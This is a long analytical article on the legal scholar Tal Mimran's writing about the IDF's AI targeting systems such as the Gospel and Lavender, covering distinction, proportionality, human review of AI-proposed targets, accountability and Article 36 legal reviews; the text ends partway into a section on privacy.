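# Tal Mimran on artificial intelligence, cyber operations and the law of armed conflict

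## Mimran's career, the law he applies and the Israeli systems he describes

Tal Mimran is an Israeli international lawyer who writes about how international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to new military technology. His main subjects are the artificial intelligence that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) uses to find targets, and the cyber operations of Israel and its adversaries, chiefly Iran. Most of this work dates from 2020 onwards, and much of it appeared in legal blogs and short articles. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, journalists also asked him to explain how the IDF chooses targets.

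### Career and works

Mimran earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, supervised him and has regularly co-written with him since. Mimran teaches a course on law, technology and security at Sapir College. His staff page there, *Dr. Mimran Tal*, lists a 2021 prize for his dissertation and postdoctoral work at the Hebrew University from 2021 to 2023.

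He has also worked for the state. He was in the Justice Ministry's department for international agreements and litigation, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's profile *Tal Mimran*, and represented Israel before UN human rights bodies, according to *Dr. Tal Mimran*, a profile from the Israeli policy institute Tachlith. On reserve duty he was an operational legal adviser to the chief of the IDF's southern command, which is responsible for Gaza. An older Hebrew University profile instead lists him in the IDF's international law department, which may be another name for the same job. None of these profiles gives dates for his work at the ministry or in the army.

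The bylines on his articles make the academic posts easier to date, if only roughly, though some may have begun earlier than the table shows.

| Institution | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| International Law Forum, Hebrew University | Academic coordinator or director | 2014–2024 |
| Federmann Cyber Security Research Center, Hebrew University | Research director | By December 2020, still in December 2023 |
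| Federmann Center | Research fellow | By April 2024, still in Winter 2026 |
| Zefat Academic College | Adjunct lecturer, then associate professor | Adjunct in March 2023; associate professor by February 2024, still in Winter 2026 |
| Tachlith Institute | Programme head, then senior fellow | Programme head by December 2020; senior fellow by 2025, still in Winter 2026 |
| NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn | Conference selection committees, working groups | Committees for 2023; working groups by October 2025, still in Winter 2026 |

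He has written on house demolitions, the Islamic State and the immunity of state officials too. The main works on technology and war are these:

- December 2020: Mimran and Shany (2020), in *Israel, Cyberattacks and International Law*, discussed a speech in which an Israeli official set out the state's view of the law on cyberattacks.
- 2022: a book chapter with Shany on privacy in the legal review of new military technology.
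- 2022: *Between Israel and Iran*, in the Baltic Yearbook of International Law, on Middle Eastern attitudes to law in cyberspace.
- March 2023: *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023), with Lior Weinstein, his first piece on the IDF's AI. It came out on Articles of War, a blog of the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, West Point.
- November 2023: a post on the cyber side of the Gaza war, also on Articles of War.
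- February 2024: Articles of War's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), a survey of the IDF's systems with Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco.
- April 2024: Mimran and Dahan, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, went over the same systems again after the first press reports on one called Lavender.
- 2025: an article in a University of Pennsylvania law journal on Microsoft's role in Ukraine and the duties of companies.
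- October 2025: an essay on hybrid warfare between Iran and Israel, with Daphna Canetti and Gal Dor, in The Loop, a political science blog.
- Winter 2026: Mimran (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, restated his position on military AI for the legal magazine JUSTICE.

Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that Mimran had worked for the government on targeting during earlier operations. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, an interview with the magazine of AFCEA, a US military communications association, Mimran said he had taken part in the deliberations where experts weigh the intelligence on a proposed target and the risks, military gain and legality of attacking it. His army service therefore gave him inside knowledge of the procedure, but also a reason to think well of it, since a finding that it fails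 would reflect badly on work he used to do.

In *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a critic places Mimran and Dahan "in step with the IDF". The description fits their defence of the targeting procedure, but it fits the March 2023 post much less well. In that post, Mimran and Weinstein called the IDF's announcements about AI premature and complained that the army seemed to be learning by trial and error on the battlefield.

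### The rules on attacks

Most of Mimran's writing on targeting concerns three rules. The first is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. A rocket launcher in an orchard is a lawful target, but the civilian farmer who tends the trees is not. A civilian object can become a military object through its use, as the farmer's shed would if fighters started keeping rockets in it.

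The rule of proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. It bans attacks expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A strike on a junior fighter alone on a road would satisfy the rule, but a strike on him at home, in a block where forty people are asleep, almost certainly would not. The law sets no numerical limit. The test is what a reasonable military commander would have judged beforehand, which leaves armies considerable discretion. Mimran told The Washington Post that in 2014 the IDF accepted a ratio of one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said the ratio in the Gaza war was about 15 civilians for a low-level militant. In its public account of its targeting software, the IDF (2024) maintains that its procedures require a separate assessment for every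 strike and do not allow assessment by category.

The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians. Suppose a month-old intelligence file lists a house as a weapons store. The commander has to check that it still is one, by sending a drone if one is available, and then consider whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare the family next door. AI makes this rule harder to follow when it proposes targets faster, because there is less time to check each one unless the army adds people to do the checking.

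All three rules appear in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. Israel is not a party to it, and a treaty binds only the states that join. But the three rules are also customary law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Staying outside the protocol therefore exempts Israel from very little here. Mimran and Dahan treat precautions as a customary principle, and for distinction Mimran cites both the protocol and the standard study of customary law. The IDF says that its own procedures include all three rules. Israel's absence from the protocol matters more for Article 36, the duty to review new weapons, because that duty's status as custom is doubtful.

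### The systems

The software itself is secret. The IDF first used its best-known targeting tool in an operation in 2021, and the dates of Mimran's army service are not public, so he may know far more about how people examine targets than about how the programs that supply those targets work. His Winter 2026 footnotes on the programs cite newspapers, trade reports and IDF releases. His accounts are therefore worth checking against each other, and they do not always match.

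Mimran told AFCEA that the Alchemist is the first system in the chain and collects the information. Mimran and Dahan describe it more fully, saying that it brings data into a single platform and produces both warnings to troops about threats, such as suspicious movements, and possible targets. They date its use to the 2021 Gaza operation. By Winter 2026, Mimran lists it only among the forecasting and defensive tools and no longer mentions targets when describing it.

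Fire Factory is the hardest system to define because Mimran's accounts of it differ. In the AFCEA interview, it sorts collected information into categories that might point to threats or targets, and another system, the Gospel, then turns the results into proposed targets. In the February 2024 post on Articles of War, it works at a later stage, analysing large datasets that include past approved targets, then calculating how much ammunition a raid needs, proposing a schedule, and ranking and allocating the targets. In *How to regulate AI-Influenced Weapons?*, a December 2023 interview in PKU Financial Review, he said Fire Factory identifies targets for air attack, and in Winter 2026 he again described it as proposing them.

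Outside accounts support the description of Fire Factory as a planning tool. The Japan Times reported in July 2023 that one AI system selected targets and that Fire Factory then used data on approved targets to set munition loads, assign aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region, also describes Fire Factory as a tool for planning airstrikes quickly. In the February 2024 post, Mimran and his co-authors call it a blend of two phases of the targeting cycle, target development and capabilities analysis. This partly reconciles the two descriptions, since a system that spanned both phases could sort candidate targets and also plan raids.

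Which legal rules apply to Fire Factory's errors depends on what the system does. If it proposes targets, its typical error is listing a civilian house, which is a problem of distinction. If it plans raids on targets that people have already approved, its errors concern bomb size and timing, which fall under proportionality and precautions.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) made Mimran's subject famous. According to The Washington Post, the system uses hundreds of predictive algorithms to process intercepted communications, satellite footage and social network data, and produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer places those that pass in a "target bank". Mimran told AFCEA that some of the steps are as simple as if/then rules and that accuracy improves with more data.

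Brumfiel reported that a US group that studied the 2021 operation found the data had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things analysts had looked at and rejected, because the IDF had not kept those. That is a serious gap for distinction, which depends on recognising what is not a target. It is not publicly known whether the IDF has since closed it.

Accounts also differ on whether the Gospel suggests people as targets. Brumfiel, drawing on Mimran, lists individual fighters alongside rocket launchers and command posts. The IDF mentions only physical objects. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* likewise says that the Gospel marks buildings, while Lavender marks people. It appeared in +972 Magazine, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet that broke the main stories on these systems.

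Mimran told Brumfiel that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its companion systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times faster. He told AFCEA that the systems could produce 200 targets in a week to 10 days, compared with 300 days for 20 to 30 officers, which is 30 to 43 times faster. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, described a much larger increase in a remark that The Washington Post cites, from 50 new Gaza targets a year to 100 a day, a factor of 730. These are round numbers from interviews, so it is safest to conclude only that the systems are at least tens of times faster.

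In the February 2024 post, the figure of 200 refers to the war that began in 2023, but two months later Mimran and Dahan apply it to the 2021 operation. The later version is probably right, since Brumfiel also reports that about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 came from the Gospel.

Mimran's description of Lavender has moved closer to the army's. In April 2024 he and Dahan described a system that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. In Winter 2026 Mimran adopted the IDF's own phrase, a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence. Both descriptions could be true, because a database can hold scores, but the second leaves out the scores, which are what worry people. The Washington Post's sources say that Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Sharing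 a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses can raise the score. The IDF replies that Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack and that analysts may not rely on it alone. The dispute was continuing on 30 November 2026, when Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, accused Israel of using AI to make mass bombing look legally defensible.

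Fire Weaver, which the Israeli arms company Rafael developed, is used closer to the moment of firing. It links sensors to weapons in the field and uses intelligence on a target, together with each unit's location, line of sight and ammunition, to choose which shooter should engage. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, uses radar and other sensor data to track and rank incoming threats and schedule the launch of interceptors.

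In their February 2024 post on Articles of War, Mimran and his three co-authors classify only the missile defence systems Iron Dome and David's Sling as autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. They do not consider the other systems in the post weapons. They classify the Gospel as a decision-support system, software that makes recommendations to a person who decides, and therefore as a means of warfare, the wider class of military equipment that facilitates operations.

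The claim about the other systems is too broad, because the same post covers the SPIKE LR II, an anti-tank missile with AI target tracking, which is plainly a weapon. The post does not mention Fire Weaver. Mimran and Dahan later classed it with the Gospel and Lavender as a means of warfare, although a system that picks the shooter is much closer to the use of force than one that suggests where an analyst should look.

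## Whether people still decide in AI-assisted targeting, and who answers for mistakes

Mimran holds that people still decide what the IDF attacks, and that the law requires them to. He bases his argument on IHL's standard of the reasonable military commander. He takes "commander" to mean a human being, and in Winter 2026 he concluded that there is no legal justification for a system that targets people or objects without human involvement. In April 2024, he and Dahan also proposed prohibiting such attacks.

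This inference is weaker than it looks, because a court can still ask whether a reasonable commander would have switched on an autonomous weapon. The standard ensures that there is a person whose conduct can be judged, but it doesn't settle how late in the process that person has to make a choice. The 2026 wording also covers objects, so read literally it could apply to Iron Dome, which Mimran and his co-authors classed as autonomous and which he credits with saving lives. Presumably he means attacks on people and buildings.

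He also argues on practical grounds that people can catch errors, that the public trusts their decisions more, and that someone has to be accountable when an attack goes wrong. But most of his case rests on a description of IDF procedure. He says the Gospel and Lavender are used only for gathering intelligence, early in the targeting process. A trained analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. The file then goes to the target room, where lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers examine it and sometimes reject it. Only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Mimran and Dahan want separate approval and the target room's examination to apply "without exceptions", so their account is also a standard for judging the IDF's conduct.

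### Speed and quality

According to the figures Mimran gave AFCEA, 20 to 30 intelligence officers would need around 300 days to match the Gospel's 200 targets. That is 6,000 to 9,000 officer-days, or 30 to 45 per target. His two posts from 2024 imply much less human labour, since they give the time only as "several weeks" for numerous analysts. If 25 analysts worked for six weeks, each target would take about five officer-days. The discrepancy matters because officer-days are a rough measure of how much human attention each target used to get.

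Mimran bases his argument about quality on earlier wars in Gaza, when he says the IDF would use up its best targets in the first three or four weeks and then rely on weaker intelligence. He had seen poor targets lead to violations of IHL. With the Gospel, he told AFCEA, the 200th target is essentially as good as the first. That is an advantage if the first target is good, but software with a systematic flaw will repeat it in the 200th. His claim is also hard to reconcile with a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, in which he called AI a game-changer for pace but said he did not think it was one for quality.

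Yuval Shany, who supervised Mimran's doctorate, sees the speed of AI-assisted targeting as a danger in itself. Shereshevsky (2026) sets out their joint argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. If software found 50 lawful targets a day where people had found 100 a year, an army could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Shereshevsky and Shany discuss presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful once civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets.

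Mimran's layers of approval do not address this objection, because the lawyers would be right to approve every one of those targets. Shereshevsky does say that the argument is theoretical and that it is still an open question whether armies would destroy much less without the software.

### The Lavender report and Mimran's reply

The most serious evidence against Mimran's account is +972's April 2024 report on Lavender, which Longreads (2024) excerpts. Yuval Abraham wrote it, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the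 time.

Fortune (2024) reported that the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all of them in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. By Mimran's figures, a single target used to take the equivalent of six to nine working weeks for one officer.

The report's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The 20-second figure came from one source, although +972 Magazine later attributed it to more than one officer. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds may not have been typical. But they supported the report's more important claim that the army cut back its checks. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and it reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the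 Post that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration.

The army allowed automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets, according to a passage of the +972 report reposted by iSideWith, a political quiz site. A sample of that size gives a fair estimate of the software's error rate but doesn't identify which of the remaining people on the list are mistakes.

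Mimran and Dahan called the report alarming if accurate. They cited the legal commentator Agenjo, who argued that such a process may violate human dignity because it depersonalises the people it targets and bypasses human involvement.

Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin had raised a broader objection three months earlier, in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024). They accept that there is always a person in the loop but question how much that person's supervision achieves. The Gospel bases its suggestions on statistical correlations that commanders only partly understand. Shehabi and Lubin argue that commanders already know too little about ordinary intelligence work to supervise it well, and are even less able to challenge an algorithm. Having an hour per target instead of 20 seconds would not fix that.

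Mimran and Dahan reply that the +972 report describes a very preliminary step, after which the target room still has to verify each suggestion. The IDF's statements support them. According to The Conversation, the IDF told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database". It has also said that several operational, legal and intelligence authorities separately examine any target the Gospel suggests.

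This reply describes how the later steps are supposed to work, but Abraham's source was describing 20 seconds before a bombing, not before a file went to the lawyers. If that is accurate, the IDF skipped those steps or reduced them to a formality, and the reply doesn't answer the allegation. Mimran has taken part in such deliberations himself, which gives his account some weight, but he relies on the IDF's statements for how they worked in this war. His Winter 2026 article cites the +972 report but omits both the 20 seconds and the 10%.

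### What the later checks could catch

Mimran is right that the error rate at the first step is not the same as the final error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. The table shows how many wrongly marked people would remain on the list if later checks caught none, half or nine in ten of the errors. The last column applies the same rates to a list of 37,000 people.

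| Errors caught later | Errors left, of 1,000 people marked | Errors left, of 37,000 people marked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3,700 |
| Half | 50 | 1,850 |
| Nine in ten | 10 | 370 |

Even if checks caught nine in ten errors, hundreds of people on the longer list would still be wrongly approved as targets, not counting the families and neighbours who might die with them.

The public does not know how often staff in target rooms actually catch errors in proposed targets, or what share of proposals they reject. The IDF had still not given outsiders access to its systems when IEMed published its 2025 yearbook.

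The number of strikes gives a rough idea of how much attention each target could have received. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's target factory around the clock early in the war. On 2 November 2023, the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That is about 460 a day since 7 October. At that rate, each target could have received about two-thirds of a soldier-day, compared with Mimran's figure of 30 to 45 officer-days. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because analysts had prepared many of the early targets before the war.

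In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia thinks it unlikely that a military lawyer rigorously examined every strike. Sylvia suspects legal advice may sometimes have meant ticking yes or no on whether the predicted deaths fell within an accepted rate. This is an inference from the number of strikes, though a reasonable one.

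Sylvia also distinguishes planned strikes from dynamic ones, in which an army finds a target and hits it in real time. Dynamic strikes often have looser rules and leave less time to estimate civilian deaths. The IDF apparently turned to them more as its bank of prepared targets ran down. The target room Mimran describes fits planned strikes much better than dynamic ones.

Later checks also catch fewer errors when everyone in the chain relies on the same information. According to The Washington Post's sources, an analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Mimran writes in Winter 2026 that an IDF commander must consider sensor data, image timestamps and intercepted communications, and then apply professional judgment. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a finding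 has less reason to examine it that closely.

Human approval protects civilians only as well as the rules that people apply. The one civilian death per high-level militant that Mimran recalled from 2014 is far below the ratios reported for the Gaza war. Breaking the Silence reported 15 for a low-level militant, The New York Times gives 20, and Sylvia, citing +972, gives more than 100 for a senior commander. These figures come from soldiers' testimony and press reports, and the IDF says that it assesses each strike separately. If they are even roughly right, it was people, not the software, who loosened the limits. That supports Mimran's claim that people decide, but makes it much less reassuring.

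### Automation bias and explanations

Mimran concedes that people may trust the software too much. He and his co-authors wrote in Articles of War in February 2024 that a commander is free to ignore the Gospel, but that automation bias is hard to avoid in heavy fighting. He described one cause to AFCEA: officers will gradually stop thinking critically if they have to explain every departure from the system and face harsher criticism for mistakes made against its advice. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) goes further, disputing the common view that such tools assist human judgment without influencing it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes the remaining human control as nominal.

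Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler tested this on Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026). They built a replica of a real targeting system's interface and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, who judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either a decision-support system or human analysts.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Researchers call this algorithmic aversion. It is the opposite of automation bias, and Shereshevsky reports no evidence of that bias in the study. When participants got more detailed information, the gap between the two sources disappeared. A reader who summarised the paper in the comments under Schneier's (2026) security blog post, *AI for Military Support*,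 wrote that the second experiment showed three points of source data for each strike, and that vengeful feelings towards the adversary were associated with higher approval.

This is good evidence against the assumption, common among critics of the IDF, that soldiers naturally defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence about what happened in Gaza, because people in a study do not have hundreds of files waiting, and Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single experiment. Aversion to algorithms also protects nobody if the commander doesn't know that one was involved. And Abraham's sources said the army had approved the lists for use, so orders and time pressure could lead even a soldier who distrusted Lavender to pass its targets in 20 seconds.

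The experiment's result on explanations complicates Mimran's case for explainable systems. He wants operators to be able to question what the software suggests, but more information made participants as willing to approve strikes recommended by the software as those recommended by human analysts. The researchers say that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, and they may well be right. But a target's file might list as reasons that he shares a WhatsApp group with a militant and has changed his phone twice. Both facts could be true of a civilian, and including them would make the recommendation more convincing without making it more accurate. We can't tell from a higher approval rate whether people got better at spotting mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to plant wrong targets among the right ones and count how many the participants caught.

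Mimran's more recent proposal, from Winter 2026, is more convincing. Mimran proposes that commanders learn which data feed a system, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable, and that they practise spotting anomalies in simulations. This training would teach them when to doubt a plausible-sounding explanation.

### Responsibility for mistakes

In March 2023 Mimran and Weinstein asked who should bear responsibility if an attack suggested by AI killed many uninvolved civilians, but left the question open. Later that year Mimran told Bloomberg that a mistake could "wipe out an entire family", and asked who takes the blame if the AI miscalculates and nobody can explain why. DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* repeats these remarks. He told AFCEA that the person responsible could be the programmer, the person who activates the system or the person who relies on it.

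By February 2024, Mimran and his co-authors were less inclined to treat the lack of accountability as a problem with AI. They wrote that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent" whether or not advanced technology is involved. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI created the gap, but it weakens one of Mimran's own reasons for keeping a human in the loop. Having a commander approve a strike adds little accountability if commanders rarely answer for their mistakes.

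Two months later he and Dahan came closer to an answer. They did not want to hold designers criminally liable, because the military commander makes the final decision. They asked only that designers understand how a system's limitations affect its use. This puts the responsibility on the commander, but a commander may approve a file that an analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer have all passed, with each person relying on the one before. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, so a commander who honestly relies on a wrong file will seldom have committed one, and it is quite possible that no one in the chain is guilty of a crime.

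In Winter 2026, Mimran is concerned that software whose output cannot be explained may hinder the investigations that states must conduct into possible violations of IHL. He insists that states be able to stand behind and explain every decision, and says that "we cannot compromise on this issue".

Whether they can do so depends on the same disputed question of how much analysts check. If an analyst spent two days on a file, an investigator can ask the analyst for reasons, and the software's opacity matters less. If the analyst spent 20 seconds on it, most of the reasons are inside the software. An investigation also needs someone to notice that a strike went wrong. According to Sylvia's commentary, +972's sources said the army had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants.

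### AI agents in the 2026 war with Iran

The IDF's use of AI in its 2026 war with Iran fits Mimran's account less well than its use in Gaza. In *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior military official told the Israeli news site ynet that the army had begun to deploy AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks independently alongside human operators, and that some were already operating in undisclosed systems. The official said AI was also helping the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon, and that operations on that scale would have been impossible without automated tools that synchronise hundreds of actions at once.

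Mimran's claim that the IDF confines its targeting systems to the intelligence phase cannot be true of all its uses of AI, because planning and coordinating strikes is not intelligence gathering. The claim was already a poor fit for Fire Weaver, which chooses the shooter. His claim that a commander makes the final decision could still be true, since ynet does not report that agents select targets or approve attacks.

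The harder case is Tashan, a system the air force uses to identify missile launchers immediately after they fire, so that forces can quickly destroy them. A launcher that has just fired is about as clear a military target as there is, so the risk of attacking the wrong thing is probably low. But the commander also needs to know who is near it. If the crew can drive away within minutes, the commander has only minutes to find out, which is hardly enough time for the target room's lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers to examine the strike.

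## Legal review before use and the search for international rules

A commander with minutes to approve a strike cannot find out how the software behind it tends to fail, so someone has to check before the army starts using the software. Mimran has called for such checks in each of his main pieces on military AI since 2022, relying on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

### What Article 36 covers

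When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings.

Mimran and Shany explain the three categories in their chapter of *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict* (2022), published by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. A weapon is an offensive capability that can injure or kill people or damage objects, while means of warfare also include supporting equipment. A method is a strategy, practice or tactic, including the way an army expects to use its equipment. For example, a missile is a weapon, a surveillance system that finds targets for it is a means, and starving a besieged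 town is an illegal method.

Under these definitions, the Gospel is a means of warfare rather than a weapon because it only advises commanders. In their February 2024 post on Articles of War, Mimran and his co-authors conclude that it should undergo review. Two months later, Mimran and Dahan added Fire Factory, Fire Weaver and Lavender to the systems that should be reviewed.

Many lawyers and governments read Article 36 more narrowly and call it the "weapons review". Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes an older reading in which "means" refers to a weapon's design and "methods" to how an army expects to use it. Under that reading, the Gospel would fall outside Article 36. The protocol doesn't define the terms, and in 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland said that what counts as a means, apart from weapons, was still open to debate.

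Klonowska prefers the wider reading and proposes four criteria for deciding what needs review. She asks whether an item risks breaking international law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it interprets or filters information instead of just displaying it, and whether the army intends to use it in hostilities. The Gospel meets all four. Whether Lavender does depends on whose description is right. If it scores people, it interprets information, but the "general-purpose database" described in Mimran's Winter 2026 article sounds closer to a display. That article names only Fire Factory and the Gospel as examples of decision-support systems that need review, though it doesn't exempt Lavender.

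The wider reading makes more sense. An army can change who gets bombed more by replacing its targeting software than by replacing its bombs, so a review that covered only the bombs would miss a lot. But this reading is in tension with Mimran's reply to the +972 report, which stressed how preliminary Lavender's part in an attack is, because playing down what the software does makes it harder to explain why it needs a legal review.

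### Whether Israel has to carry out reviews

Like Israel, the US is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but the Pentagon had its own instruction on reviewing weapons by 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted. The February 2024 post acknowledges that Article 36's status as customary law is doubtful, so custom is a weak basis for holding Israel to it.

Mimran therefore turns to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has joined and which protects the right to life. In its 2018 General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interpreted that right as calling for legal review of new weapons.

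This doesn't establish a duty either. According to the February 2024 post itself, the comment is a suggested and controversial interpretation, and Israel and the US are more hesitant than other states to apply human rights law alongside IHL in armed conflict. The argument depends on their doing so. In March 2023 Mimran and Weinstein had claimed only that the comment was "of relevance" to Israel, and discussed what to check "should Israel decide" to hold a review. By April 2024 Mimran and Dahan were calling review "a must", without mentioning that the comment is not binding.

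The 2022 chapter and the 2023 post both briefly make a better argument. States outside the protocol still have to obey the rules on attacks, and they can't know whether a new system lets them do so unless they check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) develops the point. To verify targets and limit civilian harm, an attacker has to be able to foresee how a system will perform, and an army can't do that without testing the system properly. Israel therefore needs to know how the Gospel behaves even if no treaty requires it to follow a particular review procedure.

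### Whether Israel does carry them out

In Winter 2026 Mimran wrote, citing a 2002 article, that the US, unlike Israel, has carried out legal reviews without joining the protocol. Israel's own statements contradict him. The Israeli diplomat Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told a UN meeting in Geneva that binding IDF directives require a legal review of every weapon the army develops or buys. Before a project is formally approved, a military lawyer carries out the review in consultation with operational, technical and health experts, and can insist on restrictions in the orders that govern the weapon's use. Israel (2019) again listed legal review among the phases of developing autonomous weapons.

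Mimran's claim could still be true of targeting software. Yaron was describing reviews of weapons, and the Gospel isn't a weapon if the IDF uses that word as Mimran does. Mimran's position would be easier to defend if he said that Israel has a review procedure but has not shown that it applied the procedure to the Gospel or Lavender.

A review of the kind Yaron described might not have helped much. She said that military lawyers consider a weapon's planned uses in normal circumstances and do not have to foresee its misuse. A lawyer who examined Lavender in peacetime would presumably have assumed that analysts would corroborate its findings as the rules then required. According to The Washington Post's sources, the army halved that requirement at the start of the war. The IDF would have had to review the system again under the looser rules. The closest thing to a second review in the public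 accounts is the random sample that staff checked about two weeks into the war.

Mimran and Weinstein had warned about this kind of trial and error on Articles of War seven months before the war. They called the IDF's public declarations about AI "premature", partly because admitting its use invited Israel's enemies to do the same and gave other states a precedent to cite, for example in Ukraine. They asked whether the army was using the tools against a technically capable enemy like Iran or to manage the West Bank. They also praised the IDF for using AI to complement human decisions instead of replacing them.

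The Winter 2026 article is milder. Mimran still sees "room for prudence" and wants reviews, which he thinks should cover bias and whether people can understand a system's output. But he adds that a review might find AI to be a powerful tool for upholding IHL, because it helps a commander cover more sources in real time. That is possible, and the war must have produced plenty of data that would help settle the question, but the IDF has not released it. Human Rights Watch says it has documented four Israeli digital tools in Gaza that rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It says the battlefield has become a testing ground, which is close to what Mimran and Weinstein said in 2023.

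### The Gospel under a three-stage review

Mimran and Dahan set out a review in three stages. They first ask whether a treaty or customary rule specifically restricts the system. The Gospel passes this stage because no treaty bans military AI and they find no customary ban either. It is therefore not unlawful in itself, though some of the angrier commentators on "assassination factories" tend to assume it is.

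They then turn to general prohibitions, giving protection of the environment as an example. They conclude that the Gospel and Fire Factory do not directly infringe any, since the systems "merely support decision-making processes". But that is true of all decision-support software. If that reason is enough to pass, no system of this kind can ever fail, and the review has little point.

The last stage is the Martens clause, under which people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where treaties are silent. Mimran and Dahan cite the International Court of Justice on the clause's importance but never say whether the Gospel satisfies it. Agenjo's argument that hasty approval of Lavender's targets may violate human dignity would have fitted here, but they put it in their account of the +972 report.

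Other lists contain more pointed questions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) gives three that it describes as widely accepted, and they closely match the three Yaron gave for Israel.

| Question for the reviewer | Mimran and Dahan | *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* | Yaron, for Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a specific rule ban or restrict it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
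| Is it indiscriminate? | Only as part of "general prohibitions" | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | Only as part of "general prohibitions" | Yes | Yes |
| Does it offend humanity or public conscience? | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The question about indiscriminate effects matters most for the Gospel. In 2023 Mimran and Weinstein wrote that a review should verify whether the IDF's tools are indiscriminate or cause disproportionate harm to civilians. The 2022 chapter goes further on autonomous weapons, stating that reviewers should assess how well a system tells military targets from civilian ones, how prone it is to false positives, especially in unforeseen circumstances, and what controls exist if it fails.

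Those questions would work just as well for targeting software. Lavender reportedly raises a person's score for often changing phones and addresses. In peacetime that might help identify militants. Once a war has driven most of Gaza's population from their homes, the same pattern fits a great many civilians, and a reviewer who asked about false positives should have spotted the problem in advance. The reviewer could approve the software, rather than ban it, on condition that the army stops counting changes of address during mass displacement, or that analysts always find two independent sources.

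Human Rights Watch points out that simulations and trials show only some of the ways such software can fail, and that data from one conflict may not apply well to another.

Mimran classifies the Gospel and Lavender only as means of warfare, but he and Shany write in their chapter that a method of warfare includes the way an army expects to use its means. If officers did routinely approve Lavender's targets in 20 seconds, that routine was arguably a method of warfare, and the IDF should have reviewed it too.

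### Privacy as part of the review

Mimran and Shany wrote the 2022 chapter mainly to add privacy to these reviews. IHL treaties give privacy very little protection, but Article 36 requires states to consider any rule of international law that applies to them. They argue that this includes human rights law, and therefore Article 17 of the covenant, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy.

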